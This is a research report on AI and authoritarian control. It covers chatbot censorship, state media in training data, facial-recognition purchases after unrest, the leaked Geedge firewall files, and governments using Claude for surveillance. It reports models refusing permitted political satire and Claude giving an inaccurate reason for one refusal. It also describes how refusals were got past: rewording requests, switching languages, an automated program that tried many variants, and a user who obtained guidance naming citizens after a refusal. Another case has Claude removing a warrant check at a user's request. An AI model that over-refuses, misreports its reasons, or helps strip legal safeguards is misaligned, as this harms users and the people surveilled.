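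The study asked chatbots to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, punish people for criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent of those about the second. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

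| Model | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |

The models' explanations were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, and its explanation was that it did not make flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made all five flyers the board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

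The board could not determine the cause. Sympathy for the rulers in the training text seems unlikely to be the main cause. When the board asked for opinions, the models were more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive countries, but they usually cited the danger to the protester. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting those countries' governments, and nearly always gave human rights as the reason. Companies may have trained their models to avoid putting users at risk, or to respect local laws. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when refusing a request sent from Australia.

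When a chatbot refuses to write a flyer for a Thai exile in Australia, the exile gets no help either way, and the Thai government has spent nothing to block the flyer. But Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash produced every flyer and limerick, so a company can avoid these refusals.

Russian companies' models behave more like the Chinese ones. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found very high refusal rates for GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russian. Some refusals in the study came from models that did not recognise the person.

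### State media in the training text

A government can also influence models that it does not regulate, because those models learn from what its newspapers publish. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese pages in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models, with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from a Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million of the pages, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with these articles. That is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

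Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the rest, so an AI company could not remove most of this material by excluding official websites.

To find out how such text affects a model, the team further trained Llama 2, an older American model, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had less effect, and ordinary Chinese web pages had less still. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country, whereas the original had called it an autocracy. The effect was weaker in languages that share few characters with Chinese.

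Nobody outside the large AI companies can run this experiment on those companies' models, so the team compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine people read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which it had written in Chinese and which in English. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. For other questions the figure was about 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes an example from the researchers. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition.

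The pattern extends beyond China. The team looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourably models described its government in that language compared with English. This is only a correlation, and people in these countries may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. But the correlation has not faded as models have improved. When Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the test with models from 2026, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89.

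Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. It is a form of flooding that requires nothing extra of a government, which would publish the articles anyway. Some governments may now be doing it on purpose. Roberts, who worked on the study, told Truex that Russia had tried to get large numbers of websites into AI companies' training data.

### A few models in place of many websites

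Roberts argues that AI is making information more centralised, and so easier to control. She compares this to the period before cable television, when people got most of their news from a few channels. Only a few companies make the best models. China can block the foreign ones and regulate the domestic ones, and most people will then use DeepSeek.

The small number of chatbots supports her view. There are 238 registered services, compared with 1,382 websites in King and colleagues' study, and officials can test each chatbot with the same list of questions.

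But people can sometimes get around a model's censorship by asking in another language, as they could with Qwen. When Ryan and colleagues showed Ernie pictures of purged Chinese officials, it refused to describe them in English and was most open in traditional Chinese. Rewording the request works more often. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that tried up to 64 versions of each request in a separate set of political requests, more than most people would try. In preliminary results, the program eventually got an answer to 74.5 per cent of the requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English.

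A downloaded model runs without the company's filter, and the state can't recall the copies people already have. Running GLM this way removed nearly all the refusals. But downloading a model doesn't remove what it learned in training, and the models that Yang and colleagues found giving slanted answers were small downloadable ones. Running a model at home also takes some skill and a good computer.

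Foreign services are less censored, but people in China need a VPN to reach them, and the Beijing students showed that few bother to use one. Those who do will usually ask questions in Chinese, so they will still get more favourable answers about the government than they would in English.

All of these leaks help only people who suspect that an answer is incomplete and make the effort to find a better one. For everyone else, Roberts's argument holds, at least while a few companies dominate. She expects more competition could weaken it.

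### Whether users believe the answers

None of these audits measured what users believed afterwards. Pan and Xu expect the effect to depend on who is asking. People who already know about a sensitive event may ask about it mainly to test the chatbot, and they learn little whether or not it censors its answer, while people who want basic facts lose more from censorship.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on persuasion. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In a smaller study, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 9 of 29 who talked to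 a balanced one.

Those experiments tested whether chatbots could change people's minds about a subject already under discussion. A censored chatbot more often omits information, and nobody has tested how much that matters. Pan doubts that the effects of persuasion experiments will last outside them, because people hear from many competing sources. That reason applies less in China, where the state controls most of the other sources too.

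To test the effects of chatbot censorship directly, researchers would give some people censored answers and others uncensored answers to the same questions, then ask weeks later what they knew and whom they trusted. They would also need to measure how often people ask chatbots about politics at all. Some do. Waight and colleagues found 822 Chinese prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but those users had already chosen a chatbot that China blocks.

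## Facial recognition, protest and the trade in surveillance

In addition to limiting what people can find out about it through censorship, a government can use surveillance to find out about them. A protest is one of the few occasions when a government's opponents have to show their faces in public. Facial-recognition software can compare those faces with a database of identity photographs, which lets the police identify protesters without stopping them.

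It is hard to measure whether this reduces unrest, because governments buy surveillance equipment where they already expect trouble. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) partly overcame this problem for China in *AI-tocracy*. Cao, Li and Yue's test of a commercial censorship system is a separate study with the same title.

The four economists found 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 using GDELT, a database of events that software picks out from news reports around the world. To track purchases, they matched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, which yielded 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security agencies. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

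### What the police buy after unrest

The team divided the data by quarter and by prefecture, an administrative area that usually consists of a city and the surrounding countryside. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), the police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

One standard deviation of unrest is 18.5 events in a quarter, far more than the average prefecture's 2.4. By the paper's summary figures, the police responded to that many events with about 0.7 of an extra contract.

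A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police technology, so the team controlled for local GDP, population and government revenue. They also used weather to predict unrest, because a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather but doesn't itself give the police a reason to buy software months later. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements, such as rain, wind and visibility, for the combinations that best predicted unrest. Two of the three strongest predictors combined local weather with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, since weather matters little when nobody is planning to protest.

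When the team counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. That figure is partly due to chance, because the algorithm splits the data at random. Over 100 runs with new random splits, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

Purchases rose slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it, so the police seem to have been reacting to events. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the pictures the software needs.

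### Whether the equipment reduces unrest

To measure the effect of these purchases, the team asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Without the control variables, the equation is

*U* = 0.92 *W* − 0.23 *W* × *A* − 0.008 *A*.

*U* is the amount of unrest, *W* is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and *A* is how much AI the local police had bought by the previous quarter. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average.

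In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather that is one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 events. One standard deviation more AI cuts that effect by a quarter, to 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 standard deviations, or about 13 events.

The team then repeated the test with other things in place of police AI. The standard error in the table shows how uncertain each change is.

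| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of weather at the average level | Change with one standard deviation more | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | −0.23 | 0.12 |
| Police AI and cameras together | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.23 |
| AI bought by other public bodies | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Beraja and colleagues say that AI and cameras together halved the effect of the weather, although the reduction calculated from the table is slightly more than 60 per cent. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which would make sense if the police never had enough people to watch the footage and could use it only once software could search it.

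AI bought by hospitals, schools and state-owned banks had no clear effect on unrest. This is a useful placebo test because if well-run or technically advanced local governments just had less unrest, this AI would also appear to reduce it. Past unrest did not change how much the weather affected protest, so the result is probably not an after-effect of earlier crackdowns.

The study can't show how the equipment affects protest. Police might recognise organisers and detain them before the next protest, or people might stay at home because they know about the cameras. Deterrence would be much cheaper for a ruler because it requires few arrests, but it works only on people who believe the police can identify them.

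### How firm the result is

The main estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.12, so the AI could plausibly have removed anywhere from almost none of the weather's effect to about half of it. The paper repeats the estimate with four sets of economic controls. Two of the four resulting estimates are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the other two only at the looser 10 per cent level.

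The placebo test is also less decisive than it looks. The estimate for police AI is five times the estimate for other public bodies, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is only about one and a half times its standard error and could be due to chance.

The estimate for AI and cameras together is statistically stronger, but the regression includes only the product of the two stocks, not each stock separately, so it cannot show how much the combination adds. In the same regression, places with more of both had about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest in average weather, probably because the police buy equipment where they expect trouble. Only the weather in this study is close to random, since the stock of AI results from local decisions.

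In average weather, an increase of one standard deviation in AI is associated with a fall in unrest of only 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 events a quarter. The equipment seems to have reduced unrest in bad quarters but had little effect in ordinary ones. Police buy AI in places prone to unrest, which could hide a general reduction in the data, but the study does not demonstrate one. A government that fears sudden waves of protest may care most about reducing unrest in the worst quarters.

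The unrest data come from news reports, so they may reflect what journalists could report. If police forces that bought AI also put more pressure on local reporters, reported unrest would fall even if people protested as much as before. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that GDELT's counts closely match those from Radio Free Asia. The first claim is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' finding that censors deleted social media posts about protests, though GDELT draws on more than 100 news sources rather than social media.

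Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of leader, and threats, such as to boycott. The team found similar results for each kind of event. The totals are hard to reconcile, because the text gives 9,267 events while the average in the summary table implies about 19,800. The team has published its data, so other researchers can check how much the results depend on the choice of events or on the algorithm's random splits.

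The purchases all date from before 2020. Better software might have a larger effect now, or people might have learned to cover their faces and leave their phones at home. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability. They measured local unrest from one quarter to the next, in a country where the Communist Party had already been in power for more than 60 years. In 2022, people protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite the cameras.

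### What police forces and companies gained

A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI replaces labour in political control. It does not show that control became cheaper overall, because the departments also had to pay for software and cameras.

The companies gained too. Within two years of winning its first police contract after a period of unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Police contracts can give a company access to large amounts of government data, such as street video, which it can also use to develop products for shops or banks.

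To separate the effect of police contracts from the effect of government contracts in general, the team compared these companies with others that had won contracts from hospitals and similar bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The companies with police contracts still produced more and were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. The export estimate is based on few cases, since the team found only 176 export deals in total.

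The study's title refers to a possible cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help companies make better AI, and better AI strengthens the regime. The evidence for the second step is better than for the third. The count of software products also gives a small improvement the same weight as a major advance, and it covers only facial recognition, so it would miss any loss of talent from other fields.

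### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2025 draft by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 export deals for facial recognition technology from 2008 to 2021, collected mainly from company announcements and news reports. China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

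China and the United States differed more in who bought their surveillance AI than in how much they sold. The team counted a country as a mature democracy if it scored 7 or more on Polity, a widely used scale of political institutions, and grouped the rest as autocracies and weak democracies. Compared with its trade in other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such pattern.

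Price does not obviously explain this. The median deal was worth $22.5 million for Chinese companies and $21.5 million for companies from elsewhere, though the team knew the value of only about 5 per cent of deals. Chinese companies may make products that suit these buyers better, or the Chinese government may subsidise the sales.

Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. This result is barely statistically significant, and in some versions of the analysis it is not significant. But the pattern did not appear for other advanced technologies or for surveillance AI from the United States. Chinese police departments responded to local unrest in a similar way.

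Election quality declined in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The study does not claim that the equipment caused the decline. A ruler who wants more control may buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year. The estimate for American equipment was about as large, though less certain, which suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than where the equipment comes from.

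The draft also looks at which countries later became consolidated democracies. One of the 21 that had imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest did, compared with five of the 23 that had imported less. Lasting entrenchment would produce this kind of difference, but the numbers are tiny. If imports had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 11 per cent of the time.

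### Surveillance in democracies

Democracies buy a lot of the same technology. The average mature democracy in the export data made 18 deals, more than twice as many as the average country in the other group. Most suppliers were not Chinese. In one 2020 deal, an Israeli company supplied technology that Brazil's federal police used against drug smugglers.

Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when unrest rose, and Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in the quality of their elections afterwards. This suggests that courts, elections and a free press can limit what a government does with the equipment. But the election measures would miss much of what police can do without changing how votes are cast, such as photographing everyone at a lawful demonstration and frightening some people into staying away next time. The data also cover only imports, so they leave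 out systems that American police buy from American companies.

Of the 23 American exporters in the data, three had announced limits on whom they would sell to. IBM ruled out sales to certain types of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to all governments. A government that one supplier refuses can often buy from another.

The Canadian company Sandvine supplied Pakistan's first national firewall in 2018 but withdrew in 2023 under pressure from American sanctions. The Chinese company Geedge Networks replaced Sandvine that year and reused some of its hardware. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), the new firewall also contains components from Niagara Networks, an American company, and Thales, a French one. A German company and an Emirati one supplied most of the technology for Pakistan's separate phone-interception system.

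### The Geedge leak

Export announcements reveal little about how buyers use a system. Much more became public in September 2025, when journalists and researchers reported on about 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge, a company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, who is often called the father of the Great Firewall. A hacktivist group then released 572 gibibytes of the company's files.

*How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that the company's first foreign client was Kazakhstan, followed by Ethiopia around 2021 and by Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. Its product can block sites and VPNs, cut off the internet in one region, locate individual users and infect their devices with malware. A government can now buy these tools together instead of needing its own engineers to build each one.

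In Xinjiang, Geedge has tested features closer to police work. One maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and browsing. Another alerts officials when someone on a list enters a certain area, changes SIM card or calls abroad. The system can also track a monitored group's locations to detect unusual gatherings, which would make it possible to find a protest as it forms. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* notes that foreign clients can receive new features as software updates. A tool tested in Xinjiang could therefore spread abroad without any new equipment that export inspectors could stop.

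Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* reports that Geedge's equipment in Myanmar monitors up to 81 million connections at once. One phone can open dozens of connections, so this is not a count of people. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* reports that Pakistan's firewall can block 2 million active sessions at a time.

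Pakistan's interception system can monitor more than 4 million people at a time. Officials can enter a person's phone number to access their calls, text messages and location. They can also see which websites the person visits but, as with the Great Firewall, not what the person reads on encrypted ones.

In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) used the leaked files to test what China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria block. They extracted 6.9 million site names from the files and checked them from inside each country. For comparison, they also tested the world's million most popular sites.

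| Country | Blocked, of the 6.9 million sites in the leak | Blocked, of the million most popular |
|---|---|---|
| China | 218,339 | 7,821 |
| Pakistan | 113,796 | 19,406 |
| Myanmar | 3,131 | 1,713 |
| Algeria | 299 | 86 |

Among the customers, Pakistan blocked more than twice as many popular sites as China did, while Myanmar blocked far fewer. So a government that buys a firewall does not necessarily censor at China's level. The comparison with China is rough, because the team tested a different kind of filter there, and the method it used for the other countries is more likely to mistake a connection fault for a block. The tests also cannot show which company's equipment blocked a site.

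Buyers give up some control over these systems. Global Voices reports that Geedge staff manage the systems remotely from China and share data about clients' internet users with students at a Chinese research laboratory. The files that Sheffey and colleagues examined support part of this account. Several of the laboratory's lists seem to come from live network traffic, and their labels appear to refer to Ethiopia. A ruler who depends on such a supplier gives a foreign company, and perhaps its government, detailed information about his own country.

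Geedge has also used licensing software from a Thales subsidiary to set time limits on clients' access. Thales says Geedge's product can function without this software.

### Governments using general-purpose models

A government no longer needs a specialist supplier for every part of a surveillance system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes state-linked users and commercial vendors who used the company's model, Claude, for surveillance between January and July of that year.

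The largest system was in Mali. One person, probably an independent consultant in the capital, used Claude to write most of the software for Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards. It also flags people who use encryption or a VPN, and estimates from the data who may be meeting in secret.

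Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the platform that generates a dossier on any phone number. With the old methods, an official at a phone company might have asked to see the order, whereas one person was able to remove the check from the new system.

Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept running because it uses the agency's own computers and a language model installed there. This makes the agency less dependent on its suppliers than Geedge's clients are. A supplier can stop helping with future changes but can't switch off software the customer already has.

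In China, officials and contractors used Claude mostly to do analysts' work. One unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams, but now a single office produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, and its reports had a standard section for anything officials could use as leverage. A local state security bureau turned its daily routine into a manual so that other staff could repeat it.

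AI also replaced language skills. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups with separate tools, then used Claude to sort them into profiles and to try to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator looked for people who were under financial stress or had relatives still in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could threaten.

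Two Iranian units used Claude to build tools for a shared system of files on citizens. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a guide to prayer times but collected users' identities from social networks.

In the Iranian cases, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but wrote much of the software for doing so. It also refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user reworded the request and obtained guidance that named 10 private citizens for the police to "control". Refusals work poorly against this kind of use because the same database code can serve a hospital or a secret police force, and a user can split a project into harmless-looking parts.

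Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and it can observe only its own service. The report therefore can't show how common such projects are, or how many governments run downloaded models that no company monitors. It also doesn't test whether the systems work well. A dossier that looks convincing may contain errors, and mass scanning can produce many false alarms. But the report shows that people working for governments already find the technology useful enough to build into their daily work. None of these cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

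### What a small state can now buy

A small state can now buy much of the data collection and sorting that once required a large organisation. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes the barriers as falling as models become more powerful. The clearest example is Mali, one of the world's poorest countries, where a single consultant with a subscription to an AI model did most of the engineering for a national system. A government that prefers a finished product can buy one for $22.5 million, which is a manageable price.

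The saving on analysts may be greater. One of the Iranian units had seven departments, plus offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. The Chinese religious affairs office produced thousands of investigations every month. Its investigations may have been much shallower, so these figures don't measure productivity. Still, reading and summarising what people write used to take most of an analyst's day, and language models do it well.

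To use surveillance software, a government also needs access to data through phone companies and internet providers. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator requires phone companies to install the interception system, Geedge's equipment has to be installed inside internet providers' networks, and the Malian platform depends on the country's three mobile operators. Even a weak government can usually pressure a handful of licensed companies into providing this access. It has less power over foreign messaging services that encrypt their users' conversations, which is presumably why the Malian system flags people who use encryption.

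The new tools have not replaced the crudest methods either. In 2024, a year after Geedge's system arrived, Myanmar's military government ordered 74 internet shutdowns, and monitors recorded 21 in Pakistan. Geedge's product can carry out shutdowns itself, and some clients may value it partly for that. In principle, a government that could find and block a few thousand opponents would not need to disconnect everyone else, but these two governments kept doing so, at a cost to their economies.

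Someone also has to act on the results. A Pakistani journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, officials visited people he had phoned and asked why he had called them. He now goes months without speaking to his family because he fears making them targets. Software can list a person's contacts in seconds, but it was the visits that made him afraid. If AI makes these lists much longer, a government with few reliable officers will have to ignore most of the names, or rely on people not knowing how few of them it can visit.

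## Prediction errors: rare dissent and self-censored data

A list of suspects is useful to the police only if enough of the people on it are real opponents. Few people in any country are planning to challenge the government, so even accurate software will flag many who aren't. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI cannot solve this problem. Other researchers add that people who fear punishment stop writing what they think, which leaves the software with little data to learn from.

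### Choosing a threshold

Software that looks for threats usually gives each person or message a score. To decide whom the police should investigate, someone has to choose a threshold and flag everyone above it. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also flags more harmless people, which is the trade-off behind Anastasopoulos and Lian's "calibration dilemma".

The table shows this for an imaginary population of one million people, ten of whom are real threats. It assumes that scores in each group, threats and harmless people, follow a bell curve, with threats scoring higher on average. The curves are far enough apart that the threshold in the second row correctly classifies 99 per cent of each group.

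| Harmless people flagged (%) | Harmless people flagged | Real threats caught, out of 10 | Flagged people who are real threats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50,000 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 6.5 | 39 |

On these assumptions, a ruler who is willing to miss about two of the ten threats can cut the number of harmless people flagged from 10,000 to 100. Real scores are unlikely to divide the two groups so cleanly. A journalist or lawyer who phones many dissidents may score as high as someone organising a protest, and then no threshold will separate them.

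Officials can also move the threshold. Law cites leaked material on exported Chinese surveillance systems, in which human analysts review the software's alerts and adjust its sensitivity. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such adjustments to lead to "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten control at a sensitive moment, catch too many bystanders, and loosen it abruptly after a backlash. Their main example is China's retreat from its strict COVID-19 policy in December 2022, including the health codes that determined who could travel. The example fits only loosely, because the codes' official purpose was to control a disease and the policy was also straining the economy.

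### Ten threats in a million people

The second row of the table is Anastasopoulos and Lian's own example, a system that scans a million people for ten real threats and is 99 per cent accurate. They write that it would falsely flag "thousands". If the 99 per cent applies equally to threats and to harmless people, the numbers are

real threats caught = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000.

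If ten people in a million are threats, and a system flags 99 per cent of threats and 1 per cent of harmless people, only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a real threat. Because threats are so rare (a low base rate), the system flags about 10,000 harmless people along with the ten threats. In a country of 1.4 billion people, the same rates would produce about 14 million false alarms and catch about 14,000 threats.

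Accuracy is also a misleading measure of such a system, because software that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 99.999 per cent of this population.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic holds only while accuracy stays at 99 per cent. False alarms fall in proportion to the error rate, so a system that wrongly flagged one harmless person in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms, and one that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise ten. Whether AI can become that accurate at predicting dissent depends on evidence and people's behaviour, and the rarity of dissent doesn't settle it.

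The police can also reduce false alarms by searching a smaller group with the same software. Suppose all ten threats are among 1,000 people who attended a banned meeting. The system would catch 9.9 threats and raise 9.9 false alarms, so half of the people it flagged would be real threats. But a smaller search misses any opponent outside the group, such as a general who has never attended a protest.

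Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. For example, Moscow's metro surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The police only had to find out who he was, which is far easier than predicting which of the metro's millions of passengers would protest next.

### When a second check makes the same mistakes

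Suppose everyone flagged in the million-person example goes through a second check that is also 99 per cent accurate. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it clears 9,900 of the 10,000 harmless people, leaving 100, and keeps 9.8 of the ten real threats. A third check of the same kind would leave one false alarm and 9.7 threats. In theory, then, combining systems that are each 99 per cent accurate can produce a more accurate result than any of them alone.

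But the second check may be wrong about the same people. Someone writing a history of protest may read the same websites as someone planning one, and two programs that see only the browsing records may well flag both. If *f* is the false-alarm rate of each check and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the share of false alarms that survive the second check is

*f* + *r*(1 − *f*).

With a correlation of zero, 100 of the 10,000 false alarms survive. With a correlation of 0.3, about 3,070 do.

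The correlation may be even higher for today's language models. Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If the errors of two systems for flagging opponents had a correlation of 0.77, about 7,700 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain.

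That figure is only an illustration, since forecasting an event differs from judging a person. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because an outcome that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Tests that use questions with known answers avoid this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using a second AI to check the first may therefore become less useful as AI improves.

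Adding many more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

The police can make the errors in two checks more independent by using different evidence for each. They might compare a suspicious message with the sender's phone location, or ask an informant. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human checks create a queue, which removes much of the speed that made AI attractive. AI can shorten that queue by doing some of the follow-up work. The Chinese office that investigates religious groups was already using its AI assistant this way in 2026. Rare dissent is therefore a serious obstacle for a state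 that relies on a single source of data, but a weaker one than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest for a state that holds several kinds of data on each person.

### Why a ruler may accept false alarms

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an officer spends an hour at a desk on each, the work takes 10,000 hours, or about five officers for a year. That is a small staff for watching a million people, though it would have to grow if the system ran every month and flagged different people each time.

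If flagging raises 10,000 false alarms to catch 9.9 threats, the ruler gains when missing one threat would harm him more than about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm. An independent second check lowers that ratio to about ten. A ruler who could lose his life in an uprising may accept either ratio, which would explain the tolerance for false positives that Pan sees among Chinese officials.

Arresting everyone flagged is much riskier. If one in 1,000 people wrongly arrested became a committed opponent, the arrests would create ten new threats, about as many as the system had caught. Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that wrongful punishment teaches people that obedience won't keep them safe, which gives them less reason to obey.

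Some inaccuracy may even help the ruler. People who don't know what the software can detect may avoid anything it might flag. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make obvious mistakes, and cite research showing that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it err. But people can't ignore a police algorithm the way they can ignore an algorithm's advice, because it can still lead to their arrest after they stop trusting it.

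A ruler may also have little use for predictions if he can mobilise his security forces so easily that he always does, as in the game-theoretic model by Gehlbach and colleagues.

### How people avoid detection

A system's error rates can get worse after the police start using it, because people change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian apply Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the police look for certain words, travel patterns or contacts, people learn to avoid them. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. Others leave their phones at home or go back to meeting in person.

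Opponents have more reason to do this than anyone else, so the system may miss real threats while still flagging harmless people who never thought to hide. If half of the ten threats in the million-person example learned to behave like everyone else, the system would catch about five, and false alarms would stay at 10,000.

Newer language models are better placed to keep up with disguised wording, but they have the same threshold problem as other detectors. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested several models on Chinese online reviews with disguised complaints. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews, but more of the reviews it flagged were ordinary. A small Qwen model wrongly flagged the fewest ordinary reviews, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance between finding coded reviews and avoiding false flags.

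Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, gave models a description of the ways people disguise meaning, which should go out of date more slowly than a list of banned words. On 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, this improved accuracy over the best existing scheme by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.9 for Sonnet 4.6. It was also the best of the schemes tested on 800 coded Chinese reviews, without being adapted to Chinese. The gains are modest, and restaurant customers have much less reason to hide their meaning than people planning a protest. But the results suggest that a censor doesn't have to start over each time people invent a new pun.

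### What frightened people leave out

Someone who writes nothing is harder to detect than someone who uses coded language. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 Chinese social media users, and 90.4 per cent said they censored themselves at least to some degree. Their reasons included avoiding deletion, suspension and a police summons. They were more careful about reposting than commenting, so posts that criticise the government may spread less widely than private agreement with them would suggest.

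Preference falsification, in which people misstate their views under social pressure, affects AI because a model learns from what people have written. If people praise a policy they dislike, the model learns that praise is normal and is trained on few examples of how they would complain if they dared. Even a very large collection of posts can have this gap.

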